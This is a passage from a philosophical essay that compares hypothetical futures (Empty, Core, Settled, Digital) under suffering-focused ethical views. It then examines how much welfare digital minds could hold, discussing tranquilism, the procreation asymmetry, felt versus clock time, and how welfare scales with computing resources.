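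On the views so far, happiness is good for the person who has it, though they differ on how much it counts. Gloor (2017) questions whether it adds anything in *Tranquilism*. Drawing on Buddhist ideas and Epicurus, he proposes that a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if it contains no craving for change. A craving is a felt need for the present experience to be different, such as a smoker's longing for a cigarette or the wish for a headache to stop. Pleasure is useful because it removes cravings, but once they are gone, more pleasure is no improvement.

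Gloor's example is someone lying half asleep at three in the morning, warm and comfortable. They could have two hours of the most intense pleasure of their life, but they would first have to walk through the cold for a minute, and they would forget everything by morning. A hedonist would say staying in bed is a serious loss. Gloor thinks it is perfectly fine to stay, as long as the person is content and has no goal that calls for going. Ajantaival's *Minimalist views of wellbeing* describes this as taking the "inside view", on which an untroubled state is optimal because nobody experiences it as lacking anything.

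Knutsson goes further and denies that positive well-being exists. When he examines his own experience, he finds nothing above neutral. Even after major accomplishments, he has mainly felt relief. He concedes that people who report positive experiences need not be introspecting badly and may just be choosing a different label, and he is unsure what more either side can say. This gives people who think their own happiness is plainly better than dreamless sleep little reason to accept his view.

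Gloor also argues that if tranquilism is right, being unconscious or not existing is as good as an experience free of craving. Contestabile, in *Negative Utilitarianism and Buddhist Intuition*, finds a similar intuition in some forms of Buddhism, that non-existence is a perfect state. Under tranquilism, the best possible Core future has the same value as the Empty one, and the 110 units of happiness in each life have value only because they prevent cravings. Ord's objection that suffering-focused views make everyone worse off then no longer applies, because people lose nothing by giving up pleasure they don't crave. Ord would call this a crazy view of what is good for someone. Gloor offers tranquilism only as an account of how good experiences are, and allows that achieving one's goals might matter too.

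A life can still have value for others. Vinding's *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* denies that happy lives add value, except through their effects and the positive roles they play. A friend who suffers 10 units over a lifetime and spares other people 15 makes the world better by 5. This can justify adding people to a core that already exists, perhaps children whose company keeps an older generation from loneliness. But unless the core's members help beings outside it, this can't justify having a core instead of nobody, because no one would be lonely in the Empty future.

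### Two readings of the procreation asymmetry

Many people who reject negative utilitarianism accept something close to it about creating lives. According to the procreation asymmetry, adding a life that is not worth living makes an outcome worse, but adding one that is worth living doesn't make it better. Its defenders usually argue that a person whose life is full of suffering has a complaint about being created, while nobody exists to have a complaint when a good life isn't created.

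On one reading, this favors having no descendants. The philosopher Nils Holtug argued that a few of the billions of future people would surely be miserable, and that their misery would count against creating them, while the happiness of the rest would not count in favor. If one life in a million is miserable, the Core future would contain ten thousand miserable lives a century, enough on this reading to make the Empty future better.

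*The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) illustrates the other reading with a small example. Adam, who stands for the present generation, will have a good life whether or not Eve, Cain and Abel come to exist. If they do, Eve and Cain will have good lives and Abel a slightly bad one, at −1. If only complaints matter, nobody should create the three, because Abel would have a complaint. Thomas doesn't find this compelling. He borrows Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that merely justify it. The good lives of Eve and Cain can't require anyone to create them, but they might justify creating all three. A core with a few miserable members would then be permissible, and so would having no core.

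Mogensen reaches a similar result about which outcomes are better. Holtug's argument depends on the assumption that a bad thing plus a neutral thing is always bad, and Mogensen argues that believers in the asymmetry have strong reason to reject that assumption. In his example, one person exists at welfare 5, and two more could be added. Adding both at 1 does not make the outcome worse, because their lives are worth living. Adding one at −1 and the other at 5 is plausibly better than adding both at 1, since the same people exist and one gains more than the other loses. So adding them at −1 and 5 can't be worse than adding nobody, even though one of them has a bad life.

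The same reasoning covers the Core future, in which ten thousand of ten billion people are at −100 and the rest are at 100. This outcome has almost a hundred times the total of one in which the same ten billion people are all at 1, so it is plausibly better. The outcome with everyone at 1 is not worse than the Empty future, so the Empty future is not better than the Core. A threshold view would reverse the comparison between the two versions of the Core, so anyone troubled by severe misery may hesitate over it, but someone who accepts only the asymmetry has no special reason to.

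This keeps the core from being bad but doesn't make it good. Good lives can cancel losses, but they can also cancel gains, as Broome's charge of "greedy" neutrality suggests. Mogensen imagines that one person's welfare rises from 5 to 6 and a second person comes to exist at 1. It would be better overall if both were at 5, yet even that is not better than the first person alone at 5. So the original change is not an improvement either. A defender of the asymmetry might value human survival for some other reason, such as culture or knowledge, and still be unable to conclude that the Core future is better than the Empty one.

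On this reading, a larger population has no advantage, but the quality of its lives still matters. Thomas concludes that a great many versions of the asymmetry support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives. If one life in a million is miserable, halving that rate would mean 5,000 fewer miserable lives a century in the Core future and 5 × 10^31 fewer in the Digital one.

### The world-destruction argument

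The standard objection to negative utilitarianism is that it seems to require killing everyone to prevent the suffering they would otherwise endure. Ingemar Hedenius raised a version in Swedish in 1955, against his own theory, and R. N. Smart made it famous in 1958 by imagining a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. In the Core future, using that weapon would mean killing ten billion people with excellent lives.

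Knutsson replies that the total view has the same problem. Suppose someone could kill everybody in a paradise without suffering and replace them with beings who would have slightly more well-being in total. On the total view, that person should do it. The gain is far larger in the four futures, where killing everyone in the Core future to make way for the Digital one would lose at most 10^12 units a century and gain 10^40. Knutsson finds killing to create happiness more objectionable than killing to prevent suffering, since many people already accept some killing to prevent harm, as in euthanasia or defense against an attacker, but not killing to create happiness.

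Knutsson's comparison is effective against someone who wants to abandon negative utilitarianism for the total view. It is less effective against someone who rejects both, and it is about acts of killing. He deliberately sets aside the general objection that negative utilitarians give suffering too much weight, which is the objection that matters for deciding whether ten billion excellent lives are better than none.

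A suffering-focused view also need not recommend killing anyone. Knutsson and Vinding describe versions that combine a duty to minimize suffering with rights that protect life and autonomy. Matti Häyry (2023) instead changes the theory of value. To avoid a duty to end all sentient life, *Exit Duty Generator* starts from needs rather than pleasure and pain. Mogensen adds that people may have strong reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on how a threshold view ranks outcomes. Rights would protect the people of the Core future from being killed, but the ranking could still favor having no next generation. If the core dwindled because its members chose not to have children, there would be no violence, so the objection based on Smart's weapon wouldn't apply. Someone who thinks that outcome would be a terrible loss has to explain why happy lives are good.

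### The Very Repugnant Conclusion

Defenders of suffering-focused views have a strong counterexample of their own. Arrhenius named it the Very Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of excellent lives and any number of people in torment, those people plus enough lives barely worth living would be a better outcome than the excellent lives. On the total view, ten billion people at −100 and a little over two trillion at 1 are better than the Core future. With a critical level of 20, the numbers of people are the same, but the two trillion lives are at 21 instead of 1.

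Extra weight on suffering raises the price but does not prevent the trade. If suffering counts a thousand times as much as happiness, and the lives at 1 contain no suffering, it takes about 10^15 of them to compensate for the ten billion in torment and match the core. The Settled future has room for a hundred million times that many. Strict and threshold views do rule the trade out, because on them no number of mildly happy people can make up for ten billion in torment. (A ceiling on the value of good lives can block it too, if bad lives have no ceiling or a separate one that is high enough.)

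The strict view faces the reverse problem, which its critics describe as a choice between a near-perfect paradise and a small hell. If 10^38 blissful digital minds each have one unit of suffering in their lives, their suffering adds up to 10^38 units. Ten billion people in torment, with 100 units each, have only 10^12, so a strict negative utilitarian has to prefer the hell. One chapter of the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) answers the objection by comparing repugnant conclusions on the two sides. A threshold view, on which small pains never add up to torment and small pleasures never make up for it, avoids both results but requires the sharp break that Ord objects to.

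### A core with no suffering

Suppose the machines could protect people so well that nobody in the core ever suffered, not even from boredom or an unmet craving. The views then divide:

| View | Core without suffering, compared with Empty | Adding more such lives |
|---|---|---|
| Extra weight on suffering | Better | Improves the outcome |
| Strict, happiness ignored | Equally good | Makes no difference |
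| Strict, happiness breaks ties | Better | Improves the outcome |
| Threshold | Better | Improves the outcome |
| Tranquilism | Equally good | Makes no difference |
| Procreation asymmetry | Neither better nor worse | Makes it neither better nor worse |

Even David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm for people as they actually are, says we should be indifferent between never existing and a life with no suffering at all. Mogensen uses this concession against him. A life with two periods of mild pleasure, each at welfare level 1, contains no suffering, so it is no worse than never existing. A life at 5 and then −1 seems better than that, so it can't be worse than never existing either, although it contains some suffering. Benatar could resist this argument only by denying that pain at one time is ever worth having for greater happiness at another.

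No row in the table favors a small population over a large one. If suffering is exactly zero, the Digital future is at least as acceptable as the Core, and far better on three of the six views. The tie-breaking version is the most extreme. Under it, a future with 10^38 perfectly happy minds is the best of the four, but if one of those minds feels even a slight pain, that future is worse than one with no minds at all.

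The case for keeping the core small therefore rests on the chance of failure. Over a billion years the Core future contains 10^17 lives, so the expected number below the threshold is less than one only if the failure rate is below one in 10^17. The rate would have to be below one in 10^13 for a core of a million people, and below one in 10^45 for the Digital future. Even a perfect record over all 117 billion human lives so far could not show that the rate is much lower than one in 10^11, and the actual record is far from perfect, so people would have to trust the machines' design instead of experience.

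Someone who gives absolute priority to avoiding such lives, and counts every chance of one, should prefer the Empty future whenever the rate of such lives is above zero. They can permit a core only if they tolerate some risk, and the amount of risk they accept limits how many people may ever live in it. If they accept one expected life below the threshold and the rate is one in a million, the limit is a million lives, which could be a million people for one century or ten thousand people at a time for ten thousand years.

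## How much welfare a single mind could hold

Every life in the four futures has a lifetime welfare of 100, but a mind might be able to have far more. If each member of the core had a lifetime welfare of 1,000 or a million, a core of ten billion would have more value on any theory that adds welfare without a ceiling. How high lifetime welfare can go depends partly on what welfare is and partly on a mind's welfare capacity, the range of welfare from worst to best that it can have in a given time.

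Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* lists nine ways digital minds could get more welfare than humans from the same resources. Fast copying and a low cost of living allow more minds but don't improve any one of them. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, as in one of the paper's examples, it would support 120 times as much life. Changing the size of a mind raises the separate question of whether a few large minds are better than many small ones. The other six ways raise the welfare of a single mind, and the table lists them along with longer life. Objective-list theories, which appear in the last row, hold that things such as knowledge and friendship are good for people whatever they feel about them.

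| Change | What it increases | Theory of welfare it needs | Open to biological brains? | Where it may stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer life | Years of experience | Almost any | Yes, if medicine can stop aging | The lifespan of the civilization |
| Faster mind | Felt time per calendar year | Any on which felt time counts | No, unless people become software | The top speed of the hardware |
| Better balance | Share of time spent in pleasure | Hedonism, or any other that counts pleasure | Yes, at some risk to personality | The brain's best level, all the time |
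| More intense pleasure | The best level itself | Hedonism, or any other that counts pleasure | No, if it means going beyond what brains can feel | Unknown |
| Cheaper desires | How easily desires come true | Desire fulfilment | Partly | Every desire fulfilled |
| Stronger desires | The weight of each fulfilled desire | Desire fulfilment | Unclear | Unclear, for lack of a common scale |
| Knowledge, achievement, friendship | The amount of each good | Objective list | Partly | Different for each good |

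### Longer lives and faster minds

Someone who stays at the same level for a thousand years instead of a hundred has a lifetime welfare of 1,000 instead of 100. On the total view, this makes no difference to the Core future if ten billion people are still alive at any time. There are a tenth as many lives, so it still produces 10^12 units a century. Longer lives do help the core on the average view, which goes by lifetime welfare, and on a critical-level view, which subtracts the critical level from each life. With a critical level of 20, ten lives at 100 contribute 800, while one life at 1,000 contributes 980. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that each additional year might add less to a life than the year before. On the total view, a few very long lives would then be worth much less than many shorter ones.

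Speed could make a bigger difference. Computer circuits run millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think thousands of times faster than people, and perhaps millions. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would experience a thousand years of thought and feeling in each calendar year. If we count the years it experiences instead of calendar years, a century at the same level of welfare is worth 100,000 units instead of 100.

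But running a mind faster takes more computing power. Shulman and Bostrom cite the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that doubling a mind's speed would take close to double the hardware, up to speeds well above human. Beyond that, as the technology nears its limits, each further gain takes more hardware. The hardware for one mind at a thousand times human speed could therefore run about a thousand minds at human speed, with about as much felt life in total. But speed gives more life to a digital mind that already exists, which matters to people who care about making existing beings better off but see no value in adding new ones.

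### Felt time or clock time

The figure of 100,000 assumes that welfare depends on how long a mind's experiences feel to it. Mogensen (2025), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, argues against this assumption, using pain as his main example. He grants that the assumption is natural, because people usually judge how well a life goes from the point of view of whoever lives it. Mistaken beliefs about time make no difference by themselves, since someone who is in pain for six minutes but thinks it was five is no better off. If anything subjective about time matters, it has to be the feeling of time passing slowly or quickly, so Mogensen asks what that feeling consists of.

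The sense that time has slowed may come from the speed of thought. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said that the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips explain such reports by saying that thoughts race in an emergency, so events outside seem slow by comparison. Mogensen finds this psychologically plausible but sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer's other thoughts are faster. Racing thoughts might make the pain more intense, but that would not change its duration.

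Experience may also come in separate frames, like film, with more frames making an event feel longer. Some evidence for this is that a spinning disk can appear to turn backward even in steady light, as wagon wheels do in films. Mogensen objects that a mind with continuous experience also seems possible. Such a mind might have only one frame between waking and sleeping, so if the number of frames determined how bad a pain was, eight hours of pain would be no worse for it than one second.

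He considers two ways to rescue the idea that frames matter. Faster frames might pick out brief peaks of pain that slower ones average away, which would be worse for the sufferer if doubling a pain's intensity more than doubles its badness. But a steady pain has no peaks. Alternatively, consciousness might flicker, with frames that last x milliseconds and gaps of y milliseconds between them. Faster frames would shrink the gaps, so that pain filled more of each minute. This can make the pain worse by a factor of at most:

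1 + y/x

If frames of experience last 40 milliseconds and the gaps between them last 10, a speed-up can make pain at most 1.25 times as bad. It could make pain a million times as bad only if experience filled about a millionth of ordinary waking life. On this account, how bad pain is still depends on how much clock time it fills.

Many people find a thought experiment more convincing than any theory of frames. In it, tiny probes record everything that happens in Simone's nervous system from birth to death, and computers later replay the recording. One replay takes less than an hour and another takes decades. If simulations can be conscious, each copy has exactly Simone's experiences and cannot tell how fast she is running. It seems strange to say that the slow copy's pleasures are worth far more than the fast copy's.

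Mogensen replies that we can call two experiences indistinguishable only after matching the moments of one to the moments of the other. Matching them by clock time makes Simone's copies differ, while matching them by felt time assumes what the argument is meant to prove. Allowing any one-to-one match would make some experiences indistinguishable even though one is worse than the other. Suppose a mind with almost no memory could feel a constant pain for either one second or two. Each moment t in the shorter pain matches the moment 2t in the longer one, and no matched pair differs, yet the longer pain is surely worse. Mogensen compares this to a point made in 2013 by the philosopher Geoffrey Lee, who also rejected several attempts to define felt duration by how densely a mind processes information.

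The two-second pain is a better objection to the argument from indistinguishability than to felt time itself. A defender of felt time can agree that this pain is worse, since the mind in the example goes through twice as much at the same speed. Counting by clock time also has an awkward consequence. If experiences last as long as the computations behind them, slowing a simulation makes its pleasures last longer, and so count for more, without using any more computation. The computing power of one star could run 10^25 digital minds at human speed or, ignoring memory, 10^28 at a thousandth of that speed. Each slow mind would still get its 100 units a century, so switching to slow minds would make the Digital future a thousand times as good.

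The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open question whether to measure a mind's welfare by clock time or felt time, and the question still looks open. Running a mind faster could multiply its welfare by a million if felt time counts, but may add almost nothing if clock time does.

### Better and stronger pleasures

Human pleasures and pains evolved because they motivated behavior that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not it made them happy. Appetite limits the pleasure of food, few people can have high status, and boredom dulls most repeated pleasures. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that designers could loosen these limits in digital minds and remove much of the pain.

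At most, a better balance could keep a mind at its best level all the time. If an average moment in an excellent human life is a tenth as good as the best one, the ideal balance would multiply welfare by ten. Removing only the suffering would achieve much less. A life with 110 units of happiness and 10 of suffering would rise from a net 100 to 110. People could also gain from a better balance, though Shulman and Bostrom expect this to be harder to achieve in people than in newly designed minds. It might take brain surgery or elaborate use of drugs, and a drastic change could destroy someone's personal identity or other things that people value in human nature.

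The idea that a mind could feel greater pleasure than any brain can is more speculative. Shulman and Bostrom defend it by comparing what our ancestors stood to lose in painful events with what they stood to gain in pleasurable ones. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, but no single meal or mating can improve them as much in so short a time, and starving takes weeks. If the intensity of a feeling matches the effort it has to motivate, evolution would have tended to make the worst pains more intense, second for second, than the best pleasures. Someone designing a mind would not be bound by this asymmetry and could make its pleasures as good as the worst torments are bad.

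The argument supports only a limited gain. If the worst pain is ten times as intense as the best pleasure, for example, closing the gap would make the best pleasure ten times as intense, but the argument doesn't show that pleasure could go further. A feeling that takes up a mind's whole attention might already be as intense as a feeling can be. Shulman and Bostrom answer that a larger and "more conscious" mind could still contain more of that feeling, but this depends on whether consciousness comes in degrees and, if so, what those degrees are.

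### What people report about intensity

Some people describe experiences far better than ordinary life. Moorhouse and MacAskill quote Dostoevsky, who wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy. Taken literally, and assuming the bliss lasted five seconds, this means each second of it was worth about 60 million seconds of ordinary life. They think he was probably exaggerating, but still take such reports as a sign of how good experiences can get, and suspect that more complex minds could have even better ones.

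*The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023) describes a pilot survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Valence means how good or bad an experience feels, and the hypothesis is that the most intense human pleasures and pains are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest, and common enough to matter. The survey ran in 2019 on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and paid $1.75 per response. It was open to people with a good record on the platform and a master's qualification. The researchers removed 13 likely bots from the 110 responses, leaving 97.

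Respondents named their most pleasurable and most painful experiences, rated them from 0 to 10, and said how many times more intense the top one was than the runner-up. The median answer was two for both pleasure and pain. Reaching a factor of 100 requires extrapolation. About seven steps from the mildest experience to the most intense would be enough if intensity doubled at each one, but respondents compared only their top two experiences, so their answers don't show that the lower steps are as large. The gap at the top may be unusually large, as it often is between the richest person in a town and the next richest.

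The 0 to 10 ratings don't match the multiples. Ratings of 10 and 8 for two pleasures imply that the first is 1.25 times as intense as the second, but 88% of respondents gave a larger multiple for pleasure than their own ratings implied, and 86% did so for pain. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* suggests that people squeeze the most extreme experiences into the top of the scale. Gómez-Emilsson (2019), in *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain*, had already made a similar argument at the Qualia Research Institute, which funded the survey. Justin Schmidt, who rated insect stings from personal experience, said that ten honeybee stings equal one harvester ant sting and ten harvester ant stings equal one bullet ant sting. People may also exaggerate when asked for a multiple, as the survey's discussion acknowledges.

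A larger survey would help with some of this, but self-report can't show that two people mean the same thing by the same number. The Association for Psychological Science's *Measuring Pain With a Flash* points out that a 7 from someone with fibromyalgia, a painful condition, is probably much more intense than a 7 from a child with a scraped knee. Magnitude matching, which asks people to compare a pain with another kind of sensation, is a partial remedy. Junge and Reisenzein (2013) discuss the criticism that ratings may not preserve enough information to show how far apart two feelings are, which we need to know to add up welfare. People may also remember an old experience as better or worse than it was, to fit the story they now tell about their lives.

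These reports can't show what happens above the human range, because nobody can report a pleasure that no brain has had. A hundredfold range in people would mainly show how much they could gain by spending more time near the top. There is also an evolutionary argument for a narrower range. If stronger feelings use more energy, evolution should have made feelings only as strong as their function requires. A civilization with the power output of a star would have less need to save that energy.

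### What other species suggest

Welfare capacity may vary more between species than between people. Rethink Priorities' *The subjective experience of time* gives a roughly 70% chance that there are morally relevant differences in how species experience time. Its reasoning is that an animal with a faster rate of experience goes through more moments of pain or pleasure during the same event.

One piece of evidence about felt time is the speed at which a flickering light starts to look steady. According to Mogensen, people stop seeing the flicker at about 60 flashes a second and the pied flycatcher, a small bird, at 146, while the limit for honeybees, dragonflies and flies is between 200 and 350. If flicker vision tracked felt time exactly, a minute would hold up to about six times as many moments for some of these insects as for a person. That link is a guess, and even if it is correct, a sixfold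 difference is very small next to the factors of thousands or millions that Shulman and Bostrom suggest for digital minds.

Neuron counts, which helped to convert past mammals into human equivalents, are another possible measure, but more neurons need not mean more feeling. Shulman and Bostrom note that a large part of the human cortex processes detailed vision, yet blind people seem just as aware as anyone else. Adding neurons of that kind would raise the count without making any pleasure better or pain worse. A count also leaves out speed. An assassin fly can process an image and prepare to act in 6 to 9 milliseconds, whereas human photoreceptors take 30 to 60 just to start signaling the brain. Neuron counts may be a usable stopgap for comparing a mouse with a person, but they can't show that a computer with a thousand times as many parts as a brain would have a thousand times its welfare.

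### Desires, knowledge and friendship

On the desire-fulfilment theory, designers could create a contented mind without knowing anything about pleasure. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars, or wants someone to press a certain red button at least once. Some versions of the theory exclude unreasonable desires, such as an obsession with counting every blade of grass on Princeton's lawns. Other versions count a desire only if the person endorses having it or feels joy when it comes true. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could probably meet these conditions, since virtual reality could easily satisfy something close to human desires for love, knowledge and achievement.

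Cheap desires make it easier to reach the maximum but do not raise it. Someone who already has everything they want gains nothing by wanting something easier. Stronger desires might raise the maximum, but it is hard to compare their strength between minds. Decision theorists represent what an agent wants with a utility function, u, and the function

a × u + b

describes exactly the same choices for any positive a. Multiplying every number by a million changes nothing about what the agent would do, so choices alone can't show that one agent wants things a million times as much as another.

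One way to get a common scale is to give every agent's desires equal weight. This mostly rules out minds with extra-strong desires, but it could also give a digital thermostat's desires as much weight as a person's. Weighting desires by bargaining power avoids that result, but Shulman and Bostrom think it comes close to "might makes right". Human feelings seem to measure the strength of desires better than either method, but using them brings back the problems of measuring intensity.

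Objective-list theories leave more room for improvement. Shulman and Bostrom cite an account by Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas, on which the best achievements meet difficult goals through plans that divide into ever more intricate subplans. A digital mind that never lost its motivation or focus could carry out such plans on a scale no person could manage. If friendship consists of loyalty, mutual understanding and shared history, it could also have more and deeper friendships that last far longer. Moral virtue has a limit, though, because a mind that never does wrong can't become more virtuous. People with longer lives and better memories could share in some of these gains. But the theories leave open whether knowing a thousand times as much makes a life a thousand times as good or only slightly better.

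Tranquilism rules out almost all of these gains, because more pleasure, speed or knowledge can't improve a moment that is already free of craving.

### Running the same mind twice

Software also makes it hard to say how much experience is taking place. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have one experience between them or two. Both answers fit the physical facts, which are that two separate lumps of matter are going through identical processes. Bostrom argues that there are two.

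The value of the Digital future could depend on whether identical processes share one experience. Suppose its 10^38 minds all run the same hundred-year life. If they share one experience, the whole supercluster contains one conscious life a century, worth 100 units, and the Core future is ten billion times as good. If each process has its own experience, the Digital future is worth 10^40 as before. The Saturation View would also discount the copies, but it would do so because their experiences are alike, even if each copy has its own.

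Bostrom also argues that the number of identical experiences can be a fraction in some computers with unreliable parts or varying degrees of parallelism. In one example of parallelism, every circuit in a computer has a twin that does the same work. While wires join each pair, this is one computer with thick parts, and cutting all the wires makes it two. If the wires are cut one at a time, no single cut seems to create a whole new experience. Allowing fractions avoids having to choose one cut as the point where a second experience begins.

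On this view, a larger substrate has more experience only if it contains more independent copies of the process, so thicker wires would add nothing. But running a mind on three separate machines to catch errors would triple the amount of pleasure and pain, even though the mind would not notice any difference.

Even if there are two experiences, it may be unclear whether they belong to two people. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original. On the total view, the value is the same either way, but a critical-level view makes a deduction for each person, so it would deduct twice if the copy is a new person.

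### Whether capacity for happiness brings capacity for pain

Most changes that let a mind hold more happiness also let it hold more suffering. If felt time counts, a mind that runs a million times faster than a human can experience about 114 years of pain in an hour. Longer lives leave more time for misery, and stronger desires presumably make frustration worse.

Studies of drugs in humans provide some evidence that the two ends of the range move together. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* cites a study in which acetaminophen, a common painkiller, dulled people's reactions to both pleasant and unpleasant things, and another on emotional blunting in people taking antidepressants. These effects would be expected if a single mechanism in the brain controlled the intensity of all feelings. The evolutionary argument about fires and meals suggests the opposite, because evolution could have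 made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures only if it could adjust them separately. Neither argument is conclusive, since the effects of a few drugs may not show everything a brain could do, and nobody has measured how the two ends compare.

David Pearce proposes that minds could run on "gradients of bliss". Pain warns an animal that something is wrong, but a drop in pleasure might give the same warning. A mind whose moments range from 0 to 110 has as wide a range as one whose moments range from −100 to 10, and a fall from 80 to 40 could prompt it to take its hand off a hot stove. Nobody knows whether a less pleasant moment would motivate a mind as urgently as agony does. If it would not, designers might need to add separate reflexes for emergencies.

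Felt duration may also give suffering more weight than happiness, because time tends to seem slower when people are suffering and faster when they are happy. Mogensen points out that if felt duration did count, this could explain why some philosophers think an hour of intense suffering outweighs an hour of equally intense happiness. The suffering would count for more because it felt longer, not because of a special moral rule about suffering.

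Shulman and Bostrom recommend measures that make it harder to produce enormous suffering with few resources, even if this somewhat sets back human interests. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* takes this to include not creating digital minds that suffer more easily than people do. If designers can't make a mind capable of greater happiness without also making it capable of worse suffering, they must either leave the small conscious population with roughly human capacities for feeling or trust the machines to protect minds with greater capacities from the worst feelings they can have.

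## Whether a few enhanced minds can replace many ordinary ones

On the total view, ten billion people could be worth as much as a far larger population if each had enough welfare. The Settled future has 10^13 times as many lives as the Core future, so to match it, each person in the core would need 10^13 times the welfare of an excellent human life, or 10^15 units. To match the Digital future, each would need 10^28 times the welfare of an excellent life, or 10^30 units. For a core of a million people, both multiples are ten thousand times larger.

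Speed and better pleasures would not be enough to make up for a small population. Suppose that felt time counts, and that a digital mind runs a million times faster than a human one, spends all its time at its best level (a further factor of ten), and has a best level ten times as good as ours. Its welfare is then 10^8 times that of an excellent human life. Ten billion such minds would still have only 10^-5 of the Settled future's total welfare and 10^-20 of the Digital future's.

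*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* calls a being a super-beneficiary if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into its own well-being. Efficiency alone doesn't let a small conscious population match the welfare of a large one. A digital mind that is as happy as a person and runs on a hundredth of the energy is a super-beneficiary, but it would still take ten billion of them to match the welfare of ten billion people. Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the paper conflates two ways digital minds might outweigh humans. One digital mind might benefit more than any human could, or a huge number of them might outweigh humans collectively. The paper's first route to super-beneficiaries, fast copying, supports only the second claim, though Mathers allows that the subsection may just be misplaced. The distinction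 matters here because a small conscious population gives up every advantage that comes from numbers.

A few minds might also count for more without having more welfare. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-patient" for a being with superhuman moral status, whose interests would count for more than equally strong human interests. The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks this is possible, because the psychological capacities that give humans their status could exist to a greater degree. Others hold that humans already have full moral status and nothing can have more. Even if Kagan is right, a multiplier of 10^13 would be hard to defend.

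### How welfare grows with resources

Larger minds might close the gap, depending on how much welfare a mind gains from extra resources. Nobody has measured this, so the formula below is only an illustration. Let a mind with resources r have welfare

w = A × r^a

A is a constant that sets the scale, and a determines how fast welfare grows. If a is 1, doubling a mind's resources doubles its welfare. If a is 0.5, doubling its welfare takes four times the resources. When m minds share total resources R equally, each gets R ÷ m, and their total welfare is

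m × A × (R ÷ m)^a = A × R^a × m^(1−a)

If a is exactly 1, the last factor is 1 and the number of minds doesn't affect the total. If a is above 1, the total rises as the minds become fewer and larger, so one giant mind is best. If a is below 1, the total falls as the minds become fewer.

If a civilization kept all the computing power of the Digital future but ran ten billion minds on it instead of 10^38, each mind would have the output of a thousand stars.

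| a | Welfare of each mind, in excellent human lives | Total welfare, compared with the Digital future |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6 × 10^30 | about 630 times as much |
| 1 | 10^28 | the same |
| 0.99 | 5 × 10^27 | about half |
| 0.9 | 1.6 × 10^25 | about 1/630 |
| 0.5 | 10^14 | 10^-14 |
| 0 | 1 | 10^-28 |

Small changes in the exponent a make a large difference because the formula covers 28 powers of ten. No single exponent is likely to hold over that range. Using more computing to run a mind faster would put a close to 1, but only until the mind neared the technological limit on speed. If that limit is a million times human speed, a mind with a thousand stars could use a million brains' worth of computing on speed. It would still have 10^22 times as much left over, which it would have to use to improve its life in some other way.

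None of this helps a core that lives around one star and leaves the rest to machines without experience. The exponent describes how resources turn into welfare when conscious minds use them, and the Core future's people don't use the other stars. If they became digital minds and used their own star's entire output, each would have 10^15 times the computing power of a human-sized mind. With a = 1, they would together have 10^27 units a century, only 10^-13 of the Digital future's total. To replace a populated supercluster, the core would have to use the whole supercluster's resources for its own experience.

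### The best size for a mind

Shulman and Bostrom make a similar argument about the scale of minds, from insect-like or even thermostat-like ones to superintelligences with more computing power than all of humanity. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources needed to build a mind, vast numbers of tiny minds produce the most total welfare, and insects may already have a greater collective capacity for welfare than humans. If welfare grows faster than those resources, a few giant minds are best. They think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were best, though less suspicious on theories that tie well-being to human nature.

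If the exponent a is the same at every size, then an exponent that makes ten billion giant minds worse than 10^38 ordinary ones also makes those ordinary minds worse than 10^44 tiny ones. This is awkward for the Digital future as well as the core. Replacing each human-sized mind with a million minds that each have a millionth of the computing power would multiply total welfare by about four if a is 0.9, and by a thousand if a is 0.5. There may be a minimum size below which a system feels nothing, but it is hard to say what that size is. According to Shulman and Bostrom, many theories of consciousness that are specific enough to apply to computers seem to count extremely simple systems as conscious.

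A more realistic curve would probably be steep in some places and flat in others. Whatever its shape, total welfare is R × (w ÷ r), so the best size for a mind is the one that gives the most welfare per unit of resources. If that size is a million times larger than a human mind, the best number of minds is 10^32. For ten billion to be the best number, efficiency would have to peak at a thousand stars per mind, and the argument about scale gives no reason to expect a peak there. Signals between the parts of such a mind would also take years, because stars are usually light years apart, unless the machines first brought the matter together.

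### When value is not a simple sum

A critical level makes larger minds more attractive, because every mind brings another deduction. With a critical level of c, the total is

V = A × R^a × m^(1−a) − c × m

If a is between 0 and 1, the best number of minds is the one at which an additional mind makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to m is zero:

(1 − a) × A × (R ÷ m)^a − c = 0

A × (R ÷ m)^a is the welfare w of each mind. The best level is therefore

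w = c ÷ (1 − a)

If the critical level c is 20 and a is 0.9, each mind should have a welfare of 200, twice that of an excellent human life. That takes slightly more than twice the computing power of a human-sized mind, so the ideal population is about 5 × 10^37. If a is 0.5 instead, the ideal welfare is only 40, and the ideal minds are smaller than human ones. With a at 0.9, the critical level would have to be about 1.6 × 10^26 to make ten billion minds ideal, and adding an excellent human life would then count as an enormous loss. If a is 1 or more, a single mind is best, because each additional mind adds another critical-level deduction without increasing total welfare.

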